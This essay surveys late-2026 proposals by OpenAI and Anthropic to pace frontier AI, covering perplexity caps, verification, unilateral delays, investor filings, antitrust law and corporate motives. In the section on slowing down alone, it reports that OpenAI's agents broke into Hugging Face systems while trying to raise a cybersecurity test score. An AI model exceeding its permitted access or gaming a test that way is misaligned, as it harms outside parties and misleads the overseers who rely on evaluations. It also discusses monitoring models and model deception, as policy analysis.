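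Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. The limits would rise as human abilities and confidence in safety grew, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards at each limit before going further. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

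### Perplexity as a speed limit

Such limits need a measure of capability that laboratories can share. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity earlier in November, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to each word (or part of a word) that actually came next, then:

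**loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss**

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, the same as a random guess among eight words. Better models score lower, so a limit would be a score that no laboratory's models could go below until the laboratory could understand and monitor them well enough.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he objected to relying on loss. His objection was that loss measures a model after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning trains it to write code or solve science problems, so it misses much of what makes the model capable. He also argued that loss is easy to game and that limiting it would push laboratories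 towards more reinforcement learning.

The third objection can be roughly quantified using Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, which compares reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If that held for the leading laboratories, a limit on perplexity would cut progress from about 14 points a year to about 7. Ivanov treats a halving as the most a cap could achieve, because laboratories would respond by putting more effort into the later stages of training. He is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models.

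### Who would check

Anthropic's June essay acknowledges that a pause would be hard to verify. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the chips have many other uses, and a laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead. Somebody would also have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Countries have built such systems for arms treaties, but it took decades.

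In a July petition, researchers at several laboratories said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (Fortune, 2026).

Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators, such as METR, inside each company with employee-like access. They would examine training as well as finished models, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. The accord relies on an internal team, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board, and creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding. Altman and Brockman want the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model, but they did not specify how a developer would pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared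 safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

None of this would reveal what a Chinese laboratory was doing. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down such cooperation in early October, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Amodei welcomed a new hotline with China for reporting incidents, but a hotline would not provide the inspection that Anthropic described in June.

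### Slowing down alone

Anthropic wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. OpenAI also argues that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard term for this problem, but "prisoner's dilemma" doesn't quite fit what Anthropic said. In a prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory does better by continuing even if all the others stop, whereas Anthropic said it expected to stop if the others did. If that is true, the laboratories are in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where either racing or restraint can last, and they need assurance about one another. If not, they would also need penalties for continuing.

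Both companies then slowed down a little on their own. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause its training. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI later said the decision had hurt its competitive position.

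That cost is hard to see in OpenAI's sales. By September 11, the company had launched GPT-6 Astra, and people were using it so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). But a pause in training mostly affects later models, so any loss of customers would also come later. By September 11, Altman was also discussing a pause coordinated with rivals.

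Anthropic announced in November that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is a real concession because it is nearly as long as a typical lead on Epoch AI's index. The company also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days after training it. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors didn't expect these steps to ruin the company.

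They may have been unworried because the steps were small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days wholly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI from the start of recursive self-improvement to a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months for six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

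### What the time would be for

Anthropic's June essay says a slowdown would let alignment research and society's institutions catch up. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He says studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now see what goes wrong by studying current models, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

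This is Christiano's view that late research is worth more. If research on the models of 2023 was worth so little, then so was the safety research that early customers paid for, and defenders of early sales would have to justify them mainly by the position the sales gave Anthropic in 2026. Amodei's comparison probably goes too far, since Anthropic developed constitutional AI and some of its interpretability methods on those early models.

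Under the proposals from OpenAI, a laboratory would wait at each limit until its safeguards were good enough. This would give it a commercial reason to fund the necessary research, but also to make the test of those safeguards easy to pass.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic tells investors in its registration statement that the whole industry would have to pace itself, which is consistent with its essays about slowing down alone. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in such a document, so the statement is more credible than a blog post. But companies also use these filings to warn of anything that might go wrong, so Anthropic gives up little by including a warning about competition.

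The filing and the essays also describe the same progress in automated AI research. According to the filing, Claude made more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September. That suggests to an investor that the company can build better products faster, but Amodei gives the same trend as his first reason to slow down.

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because Amodei says coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A laboratory could slow its capability research and still sell more of its existing models, which matters to a company with Anthropic's compute commitments. But customers may buy less if models improve slowly, and neither the essays nor the passage on pacing resolves that problem.

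### Competition law

Laboratories that agreed to slow down together might break the law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they normally condemn an agreement to limit output without considering any justification, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

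The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is designed. If each laboratory decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal pact carries the most risk. In between, each laboratory could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test models and trigger pauses, but a court might still treat the contracts as an agreement among the laboratories. Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that would make a pause work would also prove that an agreement existed.

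Courts may not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the purpose of the law. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and suits by state attorneys general even if the federal government chose not to sue.

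This helps explain the form of the 2026 proposals. Pachocki suggested that each laboratory adopt the limits individually, while Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at certain thresholds, because developers that obey a law aren't conspiring. In June, he thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon.

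Legal suspicion of such rules is reasonable, because the common rule in Gan's race model maximises the laboratories' joint profits, which is also what a cartel tries to do. A court cannot easily distinguish a rule that makes catastrophe less likely from one that only spares companies the expense of competing.

### Reading the motives

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But he objects that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed rules for it, and was preparing to sell shares while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A limit on the rate of progress could preserve the leader's position. Amodei, quoted by Fortune (2026), responds to the charge of seeking favourable regulation by saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies.

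Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the September essay, whereas the leader's rivals should have opposed the rules if they suited only the leader. In Gan's race model, a common rule can benefit even laboratories that care only about profit. Selfish and public-spirited companies would therefore support many of the same rules, and they give up little by doing so until the rules apply.

The sacrifices companies make in the meantime are better evidence of sincerity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing the perplexity figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic delayed a training run and gave evaluators access.

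On the other side, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of Anthropic's conduct by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including $500 billion in compute deals, heavy spending on automating AI research, a draft bill that would override many state laws, and the comment that "you can't do safety from second place." Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the comment better, but called the compute deals and research spending ordinary business from before his call for pacing. But in October, a month after that call, Broadcom agreed to back a further $63 billion chip lease for Anthropic.

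Anthropic's leaders probably fear the race and also want to stay ahead in it. Amodei more or less says so, arguing that a careful company influences the others most when it leads and admitting that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This is the closest either company comes to accepting the critics' claim, but his admission is about leading, and a laboratory can lead by announcing a model that it never sells.

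Neither company says that its products created the competition that now constrains it. Altman and Brockman present commercial competition largely as good for progress and choice, and say that countries have their own reasons to want the most capable systems. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, a reason for governments to hurry that would exist even if no laboratory had sold access to its models.
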